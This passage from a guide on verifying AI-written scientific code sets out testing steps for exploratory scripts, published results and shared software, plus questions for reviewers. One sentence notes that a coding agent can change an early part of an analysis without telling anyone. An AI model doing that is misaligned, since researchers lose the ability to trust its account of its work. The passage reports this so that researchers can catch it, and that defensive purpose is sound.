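The amount of testing should depend on the damage a wrong answer could do. Barnes (2026) observes in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* that an AI can write thousands of lines of code in minutes, while checking them can take days or weeks. Few scientists can spend that long on every script.

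**For an exploratory script**, which only the scientist will use, fifteen minutes of testing is often enough. The scientist can run the script on a tiny file with a known answer, print the number of rows after each step, and compare a few plotted points with the data. Once the scientist puts a number from the script in a draft paper, or uses one to choose the next experiment, the script needs the same tests as a published result.

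**For a published result**, the scientist should:

1. Write down the equation or study design, the expected answers and the tolerances before asking for the final code.
2. Run the main test for that kind of work, such as a manufactured solution or a planted effect.
3. Run another test at the size and in the range of values that the research uses.
4. Plant a few faults, to see whether the tests notice them.
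5. Check a random sample of the real data by hand.
6. Rerun every test and the whole analysis, from the raw data, with the final version of the code.

The last step matters because an agent can change an early part of the analysis without telling anyone. In Barnes's example, a script in step 2 produces a file for step 8. If an agent later edits the script, the result of step 8 is out of date, and the researcher may not know.

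For an especially important claim, Barnes suggests rebuilding the analysis with a different AI. Before the rebuild, the researcher publishes how far each result may differ, and the new version has to stay within those limits. The check works best alongside an answer that came from neither AI.

**For shared software**, the tests have to keep working after the author has moved on. They should run automatically after every change and on each operating system the software supports. The documentation should state the range of inputs tested, and at least one other person should review the code. *Ten simple rules for building a collaborative coding culture* recommends that lab members with programming experience carefully verify any AI-generated code. This is most important when other laboratories will rely on the code.

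### What a reviewer should ask to see

A statement that "all tests passed" tells a reviewer very little. More useful questions are:

- **Where did the expected answers come from?** The reply should name a source other than the AI that wrote the program.
- **What were the actual results?** Depending on the work, these might be the errors on each grid, the rank histograms and number of fits, the planted and recovered values, the controls, or the row counts.
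- **Do the tests cover the research?** The reviewer can compare the sizes and values tested with those in the paper.
- **Which faults did the tests miss?** A list of planted faults that survived is more informative than a high score.
- **Did the final version pass?** The authors should identify the version they tested and the one that produced the results.
- **What did the AI do?** Furst suggests stating which tool the authors used, what they used it for and what they did with its output.

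Reviewers should check whether results are correct as well as whether they are reproducible. Barnes proposes a six-level scale for AI-assisted research. At the lowest level, the files on the researcher's own computer are consistent and tested. At the highest, independent researchers confirm that they have rebuilt the analysis with several AI agents. The third level requires that other people can reproduce the published results, ideally bit for bit. But a program that counts people who drop out of a study as divorced will produce the same wrong divorce rate every time. Barnes states that the scale does not show whether results are accurate.

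If the authors can run the program again, the reviewer can also design a test. For the mouse experiment, the reviewer could send a simulated data file with a planted loss of 1.7 grams, without revealing the number, and ask for the script's estimate and 95% interval. Neither the authors nor their AI could have fitted the program to that answer.
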